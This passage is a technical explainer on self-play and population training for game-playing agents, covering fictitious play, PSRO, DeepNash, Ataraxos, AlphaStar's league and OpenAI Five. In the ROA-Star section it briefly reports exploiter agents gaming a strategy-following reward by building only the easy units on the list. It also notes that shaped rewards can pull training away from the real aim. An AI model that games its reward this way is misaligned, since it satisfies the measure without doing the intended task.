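| 1 | Rock | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
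| 2 | Paper | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 |
| 7 | Rock | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | 1/7 |
| 8 | Paper | Rock | 3, 2, 3 | 1/8 |
| 9 | Scissors | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 1/9 |
| 10 | Rock | Paper | 4, 3, 3 | 1/10 |

The two methods diverge in round 3. The average opponent throws rock half the time and paper half the time. Scissors would win half its games and lose half, whereas paper would win half and draw the rest, so the agent throws paper again.

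After ten rounds, the best opponent gains only 0.1 per game against the average. The individual copies are as easy to beat as before and still cycle. To get the benefit, the agent has to play the average by picking one of the earlier copies at random before each game and using it for the whole game.

Policy gradient methods shift action probabilities gradually instead of jumping to a best response, but this alone does not stop the cycling. According to Rudolph and colleagues, the probabilities generally circle the equilibrium, move away from it or behave chaotically.

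### Training against a population of agents

Most games have both a skill ranking and some cycles. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that any game in their setting is the sum of a transitive and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, rating differences determine every result, as Elo assumes, so an agent that beats the latest copy also beats all the earlier ones, and self-play works. In a purely cyclic game, each agent's losses to some opponents exactly balance its wins against others.

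Their example of a cyclic game is the *disc game*, in which each agent is a point on a disc. An agent beats those less than half a turn away in one direction and loses to those less than half a turn away in the other. Only the agent at the centre draws with everyone. Self-play moves an agent round the disc, so it always beats its last opponent but never improves overall.

One remedy is to keep old agents as opponents. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put several such methods into one scheme, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO):

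1. The agents in a population play each other, and the average results go into a table.
2. A solver uses the table to decide how often each agent should appear as an opponent.
3. A new agent trains by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn in those proportions.
4. The new agent joins the population, and the process repeats.

The algorithm depends on how the solver weights the agents in the population. Putting all the weight on the latest agent gives ordinary self-play, and equal weights give fictitious play. *Double oracle* uses the Nash equilibrium of the payoff table. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, double oracle adds paper, which beats it. Paper is then the equilibrium of the two-agent table, so scissors is added next. With all three in the population, the equilibrium plays each one third of the time, and no new agent can beat it on average.

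Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game, but in the worst case it has to generate every strategy first. Lanctot and colleagues noticed that an agent that trains only against equilibrium opponents gets no practice in situations those opponents never reach, a weakness that matters for generalisation. They therefore gave every agent in the population a minimum chance of being the opponent.

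Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a different rule, which trains each agent in the equilibrium mixture only against the opponents it already beats or draws with. The rule is meant to preserve variety, which a population loses when its agents fix their weaknesses. For example, training rock to do better against paper makes it more like scissors. They tested the rule in two games about dividing limited resources. One was Colonel Blotto, in which each player secretly spreads 10 coins over three areas and whoever places more coins in an area wins it. For the same amount of training, their rule produced stronger populations than fictitious play, double oracle or self-play.

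In Balduzzi and colleagues' experiments on Blotto, self-play did worst when only its final agent was evaluated, but slightly beat fictitious play and double oracle when all the agents it had produced were kept. Much of the benefit in that game therefore came from keeping a population. Their own rule for adding agents is also known to fail when every agent has some quirk that only one opponent can exploit, because the population then fills up with narrow specialists.

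### The spinning-top claim

Self-play worked in Go and chess without any of these methods. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation. It represents a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of ways in which equally skilled strategies can beat each other in cycles. In this model, games that people enjoy are wide in the middle and narrow at the top. A beginner can choose between many styles that counter one another, but skill decides most games among the best players. An agent that starts with enough skill, or improves fast enough, therefore has few cycles left to get caught in.

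Czarnecki and colleagues proved only that the middle is wide. Their proof constructs strategies that use their first moves to encode an identity number. Each strategy decodes its opponent's number, then plays to win or lose according to a prearranged table. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the strategies. In Go, each player can fill 180 points on their own half of the board in any order, which is enough to encode about 1,000 bits. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. But these strategies are very weak, and no sensible player would use them.

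The evidence for the narrow top comes from sampled agents. For each game, the team created about 1,000 agents by running two standard search algorithms at different depths and with different random seeds, and added some that tried to lose. They found the equilibrium of the results table, set aside the agents it included as the top cluster, and repeated this with the remaining agents. Clusters were largest at medium skill and shrank towards both extremes. In Colonel Blotto, however, clusters kept growing with skill.

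The Go sample used a 3 by 3 board, and its two search algorithms may miss styles that a different kind of player would find. Balduzzi and colleagues had already warned that an agent that seems dominant may be part of a cycle nobody has fully observed. Researchers later found such a cycle near the top level of full-sized Go, where a program that amateurs can beat defeats a superhuman one.

The picture also suggests how many opponents training needs. In simulations with the sampled agents, small populations cycled, while populations above a critical size reached the best strategy in almost every game. In the disc game, no population was large enough. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge there is no simple way to find the critical size without searching the whole game tree, so developers cannot check whether they have enough opponents.

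### Where the guarantees stop

The proofs for fictitious play and double oracle assume exact best responses. Deep reinforcement learning finds a good response but not necessarily the best one, and if training misses a weakness in the current opponents, later agents may inherit it. Each round also requires a complete training run, and both methods can need a very large number of rounds.

Another obstacle is that fictitious play needs the average of all earlier strategies, and averaging networks' weights does not average their behaviour. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways around this. Developers can store every earlier network, which takes a lot of memory, or train another network to imitate the average, which introduces errors. Large projects have mostly used a varied population of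 agents without the theoretical guarantees, as in the league training of the StarCraft II agent AlphaStar.

With more than two players, even a perfect equilibrium protects each player less, because it rules out gains by one player acting alone but not by two acting together. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them one point. If all three toss fair coins, everyone breaks even on average and nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two players secretly agree to show the same side, the third, still tossing a fair coin, differs from them half the time and loses an average of one point per round.

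When players share interests, strategies from different equilibria can fail when paired. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Each convention is an equilibrium, but a driver who keeps left will crash into one who keeps right. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, where any equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent. Fictitious play converges in games where everyone gets the same reward, but only to one of many possible conventions. Lanctot and colleagues observed a related form of overfitting in agents that learned together, whose policies became so adapted to one another that they did not generalise well to other partners or opponents. The effect was worse when the agents could see less of the environment.

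### DeepNash and regularised self-play

Stratego is a two-player zero-sum game with far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. When two pieces meet, both players reveal them, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. A player has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The search methods that succeeded in poker track what each player might be holding, so the computation they need grows with the number of possibilities.

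DeepMind's agent DeepNash therefore used no search at all. Perolat and colleagues also avoided averaging, by changing the learning process so that the current strategy itself settles down. Their method, *regularised Nash dynamics*, repeats three steps:

1. It picks a reference policy and changes the rewards, so that a player pays for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does.
2. It trains by self-play on the changed game until the strategies stop moving.
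3. It makes the resulting strategy the new reference policy.

For the player whose policy is π, the changed reward for playing action a against the opponent's action b is

r − η log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) + η log( π_opp(b) / π_opp,ref(b) )

The parameter η (eta) sets how strongly each player's policy is pulled towards the reference policy. The last term adds to each player's reward the amount subtracted from the opponent's, which keeps the game zero-sum.

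Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so both should show heads half the time. The reference policy starts far from this, at 99.9% heads for both players, and η is 0.2. A player who switched to 50% tails would lose 0.2 × log(0.5 / 0.001), or about 1.24 points, each time tails came up, more than the 1 point for winning. The equilibrium of the changed game therefore balances winning against avoiding this penalty, with the matching player showing heads 89.6% of the time and the other player 26.3%.

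This resting point is not an equilibrium of the original game, but it becomes the next reference policy. Applying the same formula again gives about 47% and 39%, and a third round gives about 48% and 50%. Perolat and colleagues cite a proof that these resting points converge to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. A larger η makes each round of training more stable but keeps the result closer to the reference policy, so the method may need more rounds.

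The proof covers exact calculations, but DeepNash replaced them with a neural network and sampled games. Training took 7.21 million steps with 768 games each, about 5.5 billion games in total. The network also introduced a flaw that the theory does not have, because its output layer gives every legal move some probability, including terrible ones. An opponent could shuffle pieces back and forth and wait for a blunder. If the chance of a blunder is 0.1% per move, it is almost 10% over 100 moves. The team therefore added a final phase of training in which the agent dropped moves with a probability below 3% and rounded the other probabilities.

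DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs, without having trained against any of them. Perolat and colleagues describe the result as convergence to an approximate equilibrium. However, measuring exploitability would require finding the best response to DeepNash, which they say is computationally intractable in Stratego. The wins show that DeepNash was strong, but not how close it was to an equilibrium.

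### A comparison of exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that calculate exploitability exactly in five games small enough to allow it, and used them to compare seven learning algorithms. The games were a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million distinct situations from a player's point of view, far more than the small poker games that researchers usually use for this purpose.

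The team suspected that the field had dismissed ordinary policy gradients too soon. Their argument started from *magnetic mirror descent*, an algorithm published in 2023 that had done well in small hidden-information games. Each update chooses the policy π that maximises

average value of π − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old)

KL measures the difference between two policies, and η is the size of the update. The first penalty keeps the new policy close to a fixed reference policy ρ, which is often uniformly random, and the second keeps it close to the previous policy. PPO has counterparts to both, since it usually includes a bonus for randomness and its clip limits the size of each update. If these penalties stop the cycling, PPO should work too, provided that the bonus is larger than usual.

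For every combination of game and algorithm, the team tried 50 settings three times each, then ran the best five settings ten more times. This came to 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

| Type of method | Algorithms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General policy gradients | PPO, PPG, magnetic mirror descent | Lowest exploitability overall, and roughly level with one another |
| Regularised Nash dynamics | R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash | Close in some games, usually worse |
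| Fictitious play | NFSP | Close in some games, usually worse |
| Double oracle | PSRO | Poor in most games, with occasional perfect results in one version of Hex |
| Regret minimisation | ESCHER | Poor in every game |

Regret minimisation, the standard approach in poker, compares each action with the alternatives and shifts play towards those that would have done better. ESCHER adapts this method to neural networks.

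The results undermine the belief that policy gradients cannot work in hidden-information games. They are weaker evidence that game-theoretic methods are worse in general, because four of the five games resemble one another and the team tested only one version each of fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimisation. In preliminary experiments, all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps. The researchers had also predicted the outcome before tuning the methods that did worse, which is why they published every run and their code.

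Later support comes from a larger game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using plain policy-gradient self-play and a reward based only on winning or losing. After seven days on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest human players. As with DeepNash, this result is evidence of the agent's strength but does not measure its exploitability.

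### How Ataraxos combines self-play and search

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to Stratego. Its agent, Ataraxos, beat the most decorated Stratego player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Several of the researchers, including Samuel Sokota, had also worked on the exploitability comparison.

Ataraxos has one network that arranges the pieces and another that moves them. Both learn from the results of self-play games, using policy gradients. Early in training, the updates are large and a strong penalty keeps the policies random. Both the penalty and the updates then shrink on a schedule. Sokota and colleagues found that lowering the penalty too slowly limited the agent's progress. Lowering it too quickly brought fast gains at first, but the agent then stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

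They also discarded most of the training data. The move network learned only from moves that had turned out much better or much worse than expected. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and, to the team's surprise, improved the final strength.

A third network estimates the hidden pieces. In self-play, the computer knows what every piece is, so this *belief network* can learn to predict the opponent's pieces from what a player has seen. During a match, Ataraxos chooses each move in four steps:

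1. The belief network generates many possible versions of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the move network plays both sides for up to 40 moves from these positions.
3. Ataraxos averages the move network's estimates of the final positions to get a value for each candidate.
4. It makes one update of magnetic mirror descent for the current decision only, and draws its move at random from the updated policy.

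The last step is the main difference from AlphaZero, which shifts its visits towards whichever move looks best. Suppose the move network and the reference policy both give each of two moves a 50% probability, and the search values one of them 0.02 higher. With Ataraxos's penalties, the update formula raises that move's probability to about 71%, so the agent favours the better move but remains hard to predict.

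The team measured how much each part of the search contributed.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network alone, without search | 2,095 |
| Full search (1,000 simulated continuations, 40 moves deep) | 2,218 |
| Smaller search (200 continuations, 10 moves deep) | 2,169 |
| Full search, assuming that the opponent plays at random when estimating hidden pieces | 2,148 |
| Full search without the penalty for moving away from the network's policy | 1,733 |

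Without that penalty, searching made the agent far weaker than not searching. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits peculiarities of the agent's own move network, which other opponents do not share. The advantage of the belief network is less certain, because the margins of error for the two versions overlap slightly. The belief network has a similar limitation, since it learned how Ataraxos arranges and moves its pieces, which differs from how people do. The team randomly switched off parts of the network during training to help it cope with unfamiliar opponents.

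Ataraxos was also much cheaper than DeepNash.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000 |

The cost of training DeepNash is a rough estimate, because one of its developers recalled the training time from memory. Part of Ataraxos's saving came from a simulator that ran on GPUs and processed millions of moves a second, but the simulator's speed does not explain why Ataraxos needed only about a thirtieth as many games. The two agents never played each other, because DeepMind told the Ataraxos team that DeepNash's code no longer works.

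Sokota and colleagues then used the same techniques in games where the two-player guarantees don't apply. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, their agent beat the best earlier programs. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, it set new records for two to five players, averaging 24.65 points out of 25 with two. Its teammates were copies trained in the same run, so they shared its conventions, and the scores don't measure how well it would cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

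## Training runs in real-time strategy games

Players of real-time strategy games have incomplete information, as in Stratego, but they act continuously instead of taking turns. In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, constructs buildings and commands an army of up to several hundred units. A player who loses every building loses the game. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. In both games, players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings.

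The best-known agents for these games are DeepMind's AlphaStar, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), and OpenAI Five, described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). The two teams' figures show how much these games differ from chess and Go.

| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 | StarCraft II |
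|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per game | 80 | 150 | 20,000 | thousands |
| Options per decision | 35 | 250 | 8,000–80,000 | about 10^26 |

The StarCraft figure counts every combination of command, units, target and timing, so it is not directly comparable with the Dota figure. Neither agent used tree search, which needs reliable predictions of what will happen next. Both learned with policy gradients, and their developers had to find other ways to help them explore such long games.

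### AlphaStar's network and its imitation of human games

AlphaStar's network takes in a list of up to 512 units with attributes such as health and position, a coarse map, and general facts such as the player's resources. A recurrent network carries information from earlier steps forward, which gives the agent a memory. The network selects each action in parts, starting with its type, such as "build", followed by details such as which worker should do it, where, and how long to wait before the next observation. Each choice depends on the ones before it, so the network doesn't have to compare all 10^26 combinations.

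Training began with imitation. Vinyals and colleagues trained one network for each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg) to predict human actions, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then trained it further on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. Before any reinforcement learning, the resulting agents were on average better than 84% of ranked human players.

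The team also extracted a summary of the player's strategy, called *z*, from each recorded game. It lists the first 20 units and buildings in order, and the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network received *z* as an extra input, so it learned how play differs between strategies. In 10% of cases *z* was blank, so the network also learned to play without a specified strategy.

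### Human data during reinforcement learning

After imitation, the agents learned by playing against each other. The main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without discounting. Vinyals and colleagues illustrate why this training is not enough with an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds flying units and handles them badly, it loses more often, so training discourages it from building them before it has learned to use them. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of suitable steps needed to discover that flying units are useful.

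The team used human data to keep such strategies in play. Each agent started from the imitation network, and training penalised it when its action probabilities moved away from that network's. Ataraxos, the Stratego agent, has a similar penalty, but its reference policy does not come from human games.

The main agents, which DeepMind intended to use in matches, also received rewards for following a z drawn at random from human games. One reward depended on the *edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn one list into another. If z begins with worker, worker, barracks, refinery and the agent skips the second worker, the distance is 1. Another compared the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared over the whole game with those in z. Each reward was active only a quarter of the time, and in some games the agent had no z and could choose its own strategy.

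Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each use of human data in shorter training runs. On their Elo scale, a program that does nothing scores 0, the game's built-in Very Easy opponent scores 418, and its built-in Elite opponent scores 603.

| Training | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
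| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following z | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the Very Easy opponent. When the agent started from imitation of human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to what imitation alone had achieved. Of the components added to reinforcement learning, a penalty that kept the agent close to human play throughout training produced the largest gain.

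A person can also control the agent by choosing the strategy summary, z, to request a particular opening. Reinforcement learning may weaken that control. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's method at Tencent with less computing power, and their main agent followed the requested build order less closely as training went on. When they kept the z rewards on in every game, the agent followed the order more closely but improved much more slowly. DeepMind's agents played their online games without a z, so those games don't show whether the final AlphaStar would still have followed one.

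### Learning from slightly outdated games

AlphaStar's training games ran on thousands of processors while other machines updated the network, so the data always came from a slightly older policy. The standard correction, *V-trace*, weights each step by

min( π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s), 1 )

An action that the new policy would choose less often than the old one gets a lower weight. These weights multiply over a long sequence. If each is 0.9, their product after 20 steps is 0.12, so later events have little influence on the update. This is a particular problem in StarCraft because many different actions have almost the same effect, so two policies can play alike while giving individual actions quite different probabilities.

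The team therefore used V-trace only for the policy and trained the value function without off-policy correction. They also added *UPGO*, which changes the return used to judge an action. The return follows the actual game as long as the agent's next actions are at least as good as expected, then switches to the value function's estimate at the first action that is worse.

Suppose the value function rates a position at 0.1 and the agent launches an attack that raises this to 0.4. The agent then blunders and loses. If the return is the final result, the attack gets −1, and training discourages it. UPGO gives it a return of 0.4, which is higher than the original 0.1, so training encourages it.

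In a test against a fixed set of opponents, AlphaStar reached an average win rate of 49% when trained with V-trace alone. Changing how its value function learned raised this to 73%, and adding UPGO raised it to 82%. During training, the value function also saw the opponent's side of the game, which made its estimates much less noisy. Without this information, the win rate fell from 82% to 22%. The agent did not need the value function in matches, so it played without seeing the opponent's side.

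### League training

StarCraft has many strategies that beat one another in cycles, so an agent trained by plain self-play may keep switching between them without becoming harder to beat. DeepMind addressed this with the *league*, a growing population of opponents with three kinds of learning agent.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Purpose | To beat every strategy | To find weaknesses in the main agents | To find weaknesses in the whole league |
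| Opponents | 35% latest main agents, 50% all saved players, 15% saved main agents they can no longer beat and saved main exploiters | Current main agents, or earlier versions if these are too strong | All saved players |
| Return to the imitation network | Never | After each saved copy | After a quarter of saved copies |

The league saved copies of all these agents at intervals, almost 900 in 44 days. If an exploiter finds an early attack that beats the main agents, a copy of it stays in the league and the main agents have to learn to stop that attack, even if the exploiter is not good at the game in general.

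Fictitious play chooses saved opponents with equal probability, which wastes many games on opponents the agent nearly always beats. *Prioritised fictitious self-play* instead gives each opponent a weight that depends on the agent's win rate x against it. The default weight is (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates training on the hardest opponents. An alternative, x(1 − x), favours opponents similar in strength to the agent. The table shows the share of games that three opponents would get, with p = 2 as an example.

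| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal shares | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

In the (1 − x)² column, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, and dividing each by their sum of 0.90 gives the shares. Squared weighting differs most from equal sampling when there is one dangerous opponent among many weak ones. If the agent wins 90% of its games against each of 99 opponents and 20% against one more, the dangerous opponent gets 1% of the games under equal sampling and 39% under squared weighting.

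In the shorter training runs, a league with only main agents reached a test Elo of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The team also compared ways of choosing opponents in leagues without exploiters.

| Opponents | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 |
| Self-play only | 1,519 |
| Prioritised only | 1,273 |
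| Equal sampling (fictitious play) | 1,143 |

Self-play looks almost as good as the mixture on this measure, but it led to much more forgetting. Averaged over training, an agent's win rate against whichever of its own past versions was hardest to beat was 46% with self-play and 71% with the mixture.

Vinyals and colleagues also looked for cycles among the players from the full run, meaning sets of three in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. They found about 3 million that included an exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. New main agents usually beat all the old ones, so training was not cycling.

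Over the 44 days, the main agents did better against 17 strategies held out of training, while the main exploiters' performance declined. Vinyals and colleagues took both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust. But exploiters can also decline because they have become worse at finding weaknesses that remain. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) saw exploiters decline in their own reconstruction of the league, described in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, even though some opponents could still easily beat its main agent.

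### Limits on AlphaStar's speed and view

A computer can give orders far faster than a person, and could win at StarCraft through speed alone. AlphaStar could therefore carry out at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It also had to move a camera around the map to see units in detail, and could act on what it saw only after a delay of about 110 milliseconds. The agent decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to a surprise.

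In its online games, AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute depending on the race, compared with 234 to 317 for human players. These rates don't make the contest equal, because a program wastes fewer actions and places them more precisely. DeepMind (2019) set the limits on AlphaStar's actions with Dario Wünsch, a professional player who judged them fair but was also on the research team.

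Tightening the limit on AlphaStar's action rate made the trained agent weaker, as one would expect, but so did loosening it. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an agent with more actions available spends its training perfecting control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies. If so, the limit affected what AlphaStar learned as well as how fast it could play.

### OpenAI Five's rewards and opponents

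OpenAI used a simpler training method at a very large scale. Five copies of a network with 159 million weights each controlled one hero. The network received about 16,000 numbers describing the game instead of an image of the screen. OpenAI trained it with PPO for 180 days spread over ten months, using batches of up to about 3 million time steps.

PPO needs fresh data, and in early experiments learning slowed considerably when the games came from a policy about eight versions old, a delay of only a few minutes. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. The DQN, by contrast, reused each experience in its replay memory many times.

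Because a win or loss came only after 45 minutes of play, the team added about 20 other rewards for things that Dota players generally consider good or bad, a technique called *reward shaping*. A win was worth 5 points, destroying an enemy barracks 6, each unit of gold 0.006, and the death of one's own hero −1. Killing an enemy hero had a direct reward of −0.6, because the gold and experience from the kill would otherwise have made the total reward too high.

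The team then adjusted these rewards in several ways:

- They subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so one team's gain was always the other's loss.
- They multiplied all rewards except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, and without this correction the late game would have dominated training.
- They shared rewards within the team according to a setting called *team spirit*, written τ (tau).

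Each hero received (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team average. If one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, the team average is 0.2. With τ = 0.3, the hero that earned the point receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. The researchers raised τ during training, so heroes learned individual skills before they learned to prioritise the team.

Berner and colleagues also trained a small agent using only the win or loss as its reward. It learned much more slowly than with a shaped reward, but it eventually beat a hand-written program consistently. Shaping was therefore not necessary to learn the game, although the experiment doesn't show that an agent trained this way could have reached the top level.

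Shaped rewards can also lead training away from the real aim. While investigating a fault, a team member found that when 128 of the network's weights were set to zero, it won about 55% of games against the unchanged version. Training had not found this improvement, probably because the shaped reward stayed about the same.

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Each older version had a score that determined how often it was chosen, and the score fell whenever the current agent beat it. Like AlphaStar's method, this shifted games towards opponents that the agent still had difficulty beating, but OpenAI Five had no exploiters trained to find new weaknesses.

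The team created much of the variety by randomising the heroes on each side, their starting strength and the items they bought. Randomisation also helped with exploration. Early in training, a powerful monster called Roshan killed the heroes, so they learned to avoid it permanently. After the team randomised Roshan's health in each game, the heroes sometimes met a weak one and could learn that killing it was worthwhile.

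The agent played a restricted version of Dota 2. It could use only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the team removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules controlled which items and abilities a hero acquired, which items it kept at hand, and the courier that delivers items. In a short test, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, but nobody completed a full training run with 80.

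### Surgery on a running network

While OpenAI was training its Dota 2 agent, the publisher kept changing the game and OpenAI kept adding to the agent's observations and actions. Retraining from scratch after each change would have taken too long, so the team developed *surgery*, a set of methods for altering a network without losing its skill.

Suppose part of a network computes z = 2y from an internal value y, and the developers want to add a second internal value, y′. They connect y′ to the inputs with random weights but give it a weight of zero in the next step, so the output, z = 2y + 0 × y′, is unchanged. If y′ is useful, training will move its weight away from zero. The same approach works for new observations.

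Some changes allowed no exact solution. When the team doubled the size of the network's memory, they set the new weights to random values small enough not to disturb play. They introduced new actions gradually, increasing the share of training games that included them from none to all. When they had given the agent full control of a new action at once, it misused the action and began to change the rest of its strategy to compensate.

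OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries on OpenAI Five in ten months, which made the project possible in the time available. The last major one adapted the agent to a new version of the game eight days before it beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI then trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final setup, without surgery. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computing power, and won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

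Rerun also showed that the order of changes can matter. One item, the Divine Rapier, drops when its owner dies, and an enemy can pick it up. The original agent received it late in training and had no trouble with it. In an attempt at Rerun that included the item from the start, the agents became worse once they began to use it. When the team repeated the experiment without the item, the agents kept improving. Berner and colleagues suspect that the early, more selfish reward setting made the item's effects too unpredictable to learn.

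### How the two designs differ

| | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 971,000, used throughout training | Used only to vary item purchases |
| Rewards | Winning, and following human strategies | Winning, and about 20 intermediate results |
| Opponents | League with exploiters | Latest version and older versions |
| Hand-written parts in play | None | Items, abilities and courier |
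| Main restrictions | Action rate and camera view | 17 heroes and no items for controlling several units |

OpenAI Five reached the top level without imitating human games, while a version of AlphaStar trained without human data couldn't beat the easiest built-in opponent. These results are compatible because OpenAI's researchers put their own knowledge of Dota into the rewards and scripts, which gave the agent useful feedback within seconds, whereas this version of AlphaStar had a short training run and learned only from the final result of each game.

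The difference in opponents is harder to judge, because the games differ and neither team tried the other's method in its own game. The 17 heroes allow 4.9 million pairings of teams, so random hero selection alone gave OpenAI Five very varied games. StarCraft has only three races, and most of its variety comes from what players choose to do, so a league may be more valuable there.

### From short ablations to full training runs

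Both teams could do only one or two full runs, so they tested individual components on a smaller scale. AlphaStar's experiments used one map and only Protoss-against-Protoss games, and the reinforcement-learning runs stopped after 10 billion steps, which would take an agent about 2.3 days at the speed of the 44-day full run. OpenAI's experiments covered about the first week of training, with batches an eighth of the size used for Rerun.

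Such experiments can show that a component makes a large difference under the conditions of the test. The gap between 149 and 1,540 Elo points is far too big to be due to chance. The gap between self-play at 1,519 and the mixture at 1,540 corresponds to winning only 52 or 53 games in 100, and could easily be due to chance. OpenAI repeated its standard small run four times and found that results varied by about 2 points on its rating scale, where a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% win rate. It ran most of the other variants only once.

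The experiments are a less reliable guide to later training. A team spirit setting of 0 worked best at the very beginning, but higher settings soon overtook it, so anyone relying on a short enough experiment would have chosen the wrong setting. Increasing the batch size eightfold made early learning about 2.5 times faster, but Berner and colleagues think the benefit grows as the agent improves.

AlphaStar's test Elo came from games against the 17 held-out strategies and 40 early players from the full league, including 20 league exploiters. A main agent that had trained with league exploiters was therefore better prepared for part of the test, which may have exaggerated the benefit of training with them.

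### Later agents

Han and colleagues at Tencent found that AlphaStar's league did not work the same way with fewer resources. They trained TStarBot-X on one map, with Zerg against Zerg, using 288 GPUs for 33 days. When they copied AlphaStar's league, all the agents settled on the same few unit types within five days. One cause was that the exploiters were repeatedly reset to the imitation network. DeepMind's exploiters could catch up with the main agent in a day or two, but the same amount of training would have taken Tencent more than ten days. With less training, the exploiters were too weak for the main agent to learn anything from them.

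The team responded by giving exploiters a better start. Some began from networks that had imitated one strategy, and others continued from earlier exploiters that could still win some games. Hand-written rules also guided the main agent in a few situations, such as preparing the right defence after seeing enemy aircraft. The resulting league used a much wider range of units. However, the main agent sometimes adapted too closely to a strong exploiter. One exploiter walled off its base and then attacked with flying units, and for a time the main agent built air defences whenever it saw a wall, even with no sign of aircraft.

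When training ROA-Star, Huang and colleagues gave the exploiters specific strategies to practise. Some practised the main agent's most successful strategies to find flaws in how it carried them out. Others practised strategies that the main agent could not yet perform properly. At first, the second group collected the reward for following z by making the common units on the list and leaving out the crucial ones. The team then changed the reward to count correct items only up to the first mistake.

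ROA-Star also learned to predict the opponent's hidden units and buildings, and received a reward for scouting that improved the prediction. In a separate test, adding prediction and scouting to the reconstructed AlphaStar raised its win rate from 22% to 52% against one specialised strategy, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against three others.

After ten days of training with equal resources, Huang and colleagues tested both main agents against every player from both leagues.

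| | Reconstructed AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70% | 84% |
| Win rate against the most difficult opponent | 1% | 44% |

A smaller copy of AlphaStar, with much less training than DeepMind's agent, won most of its games but lost almost every time to one opponent. Its average win rate didn't reveal this weakness. The result doesn't show that the original agent was equally vulnerable.

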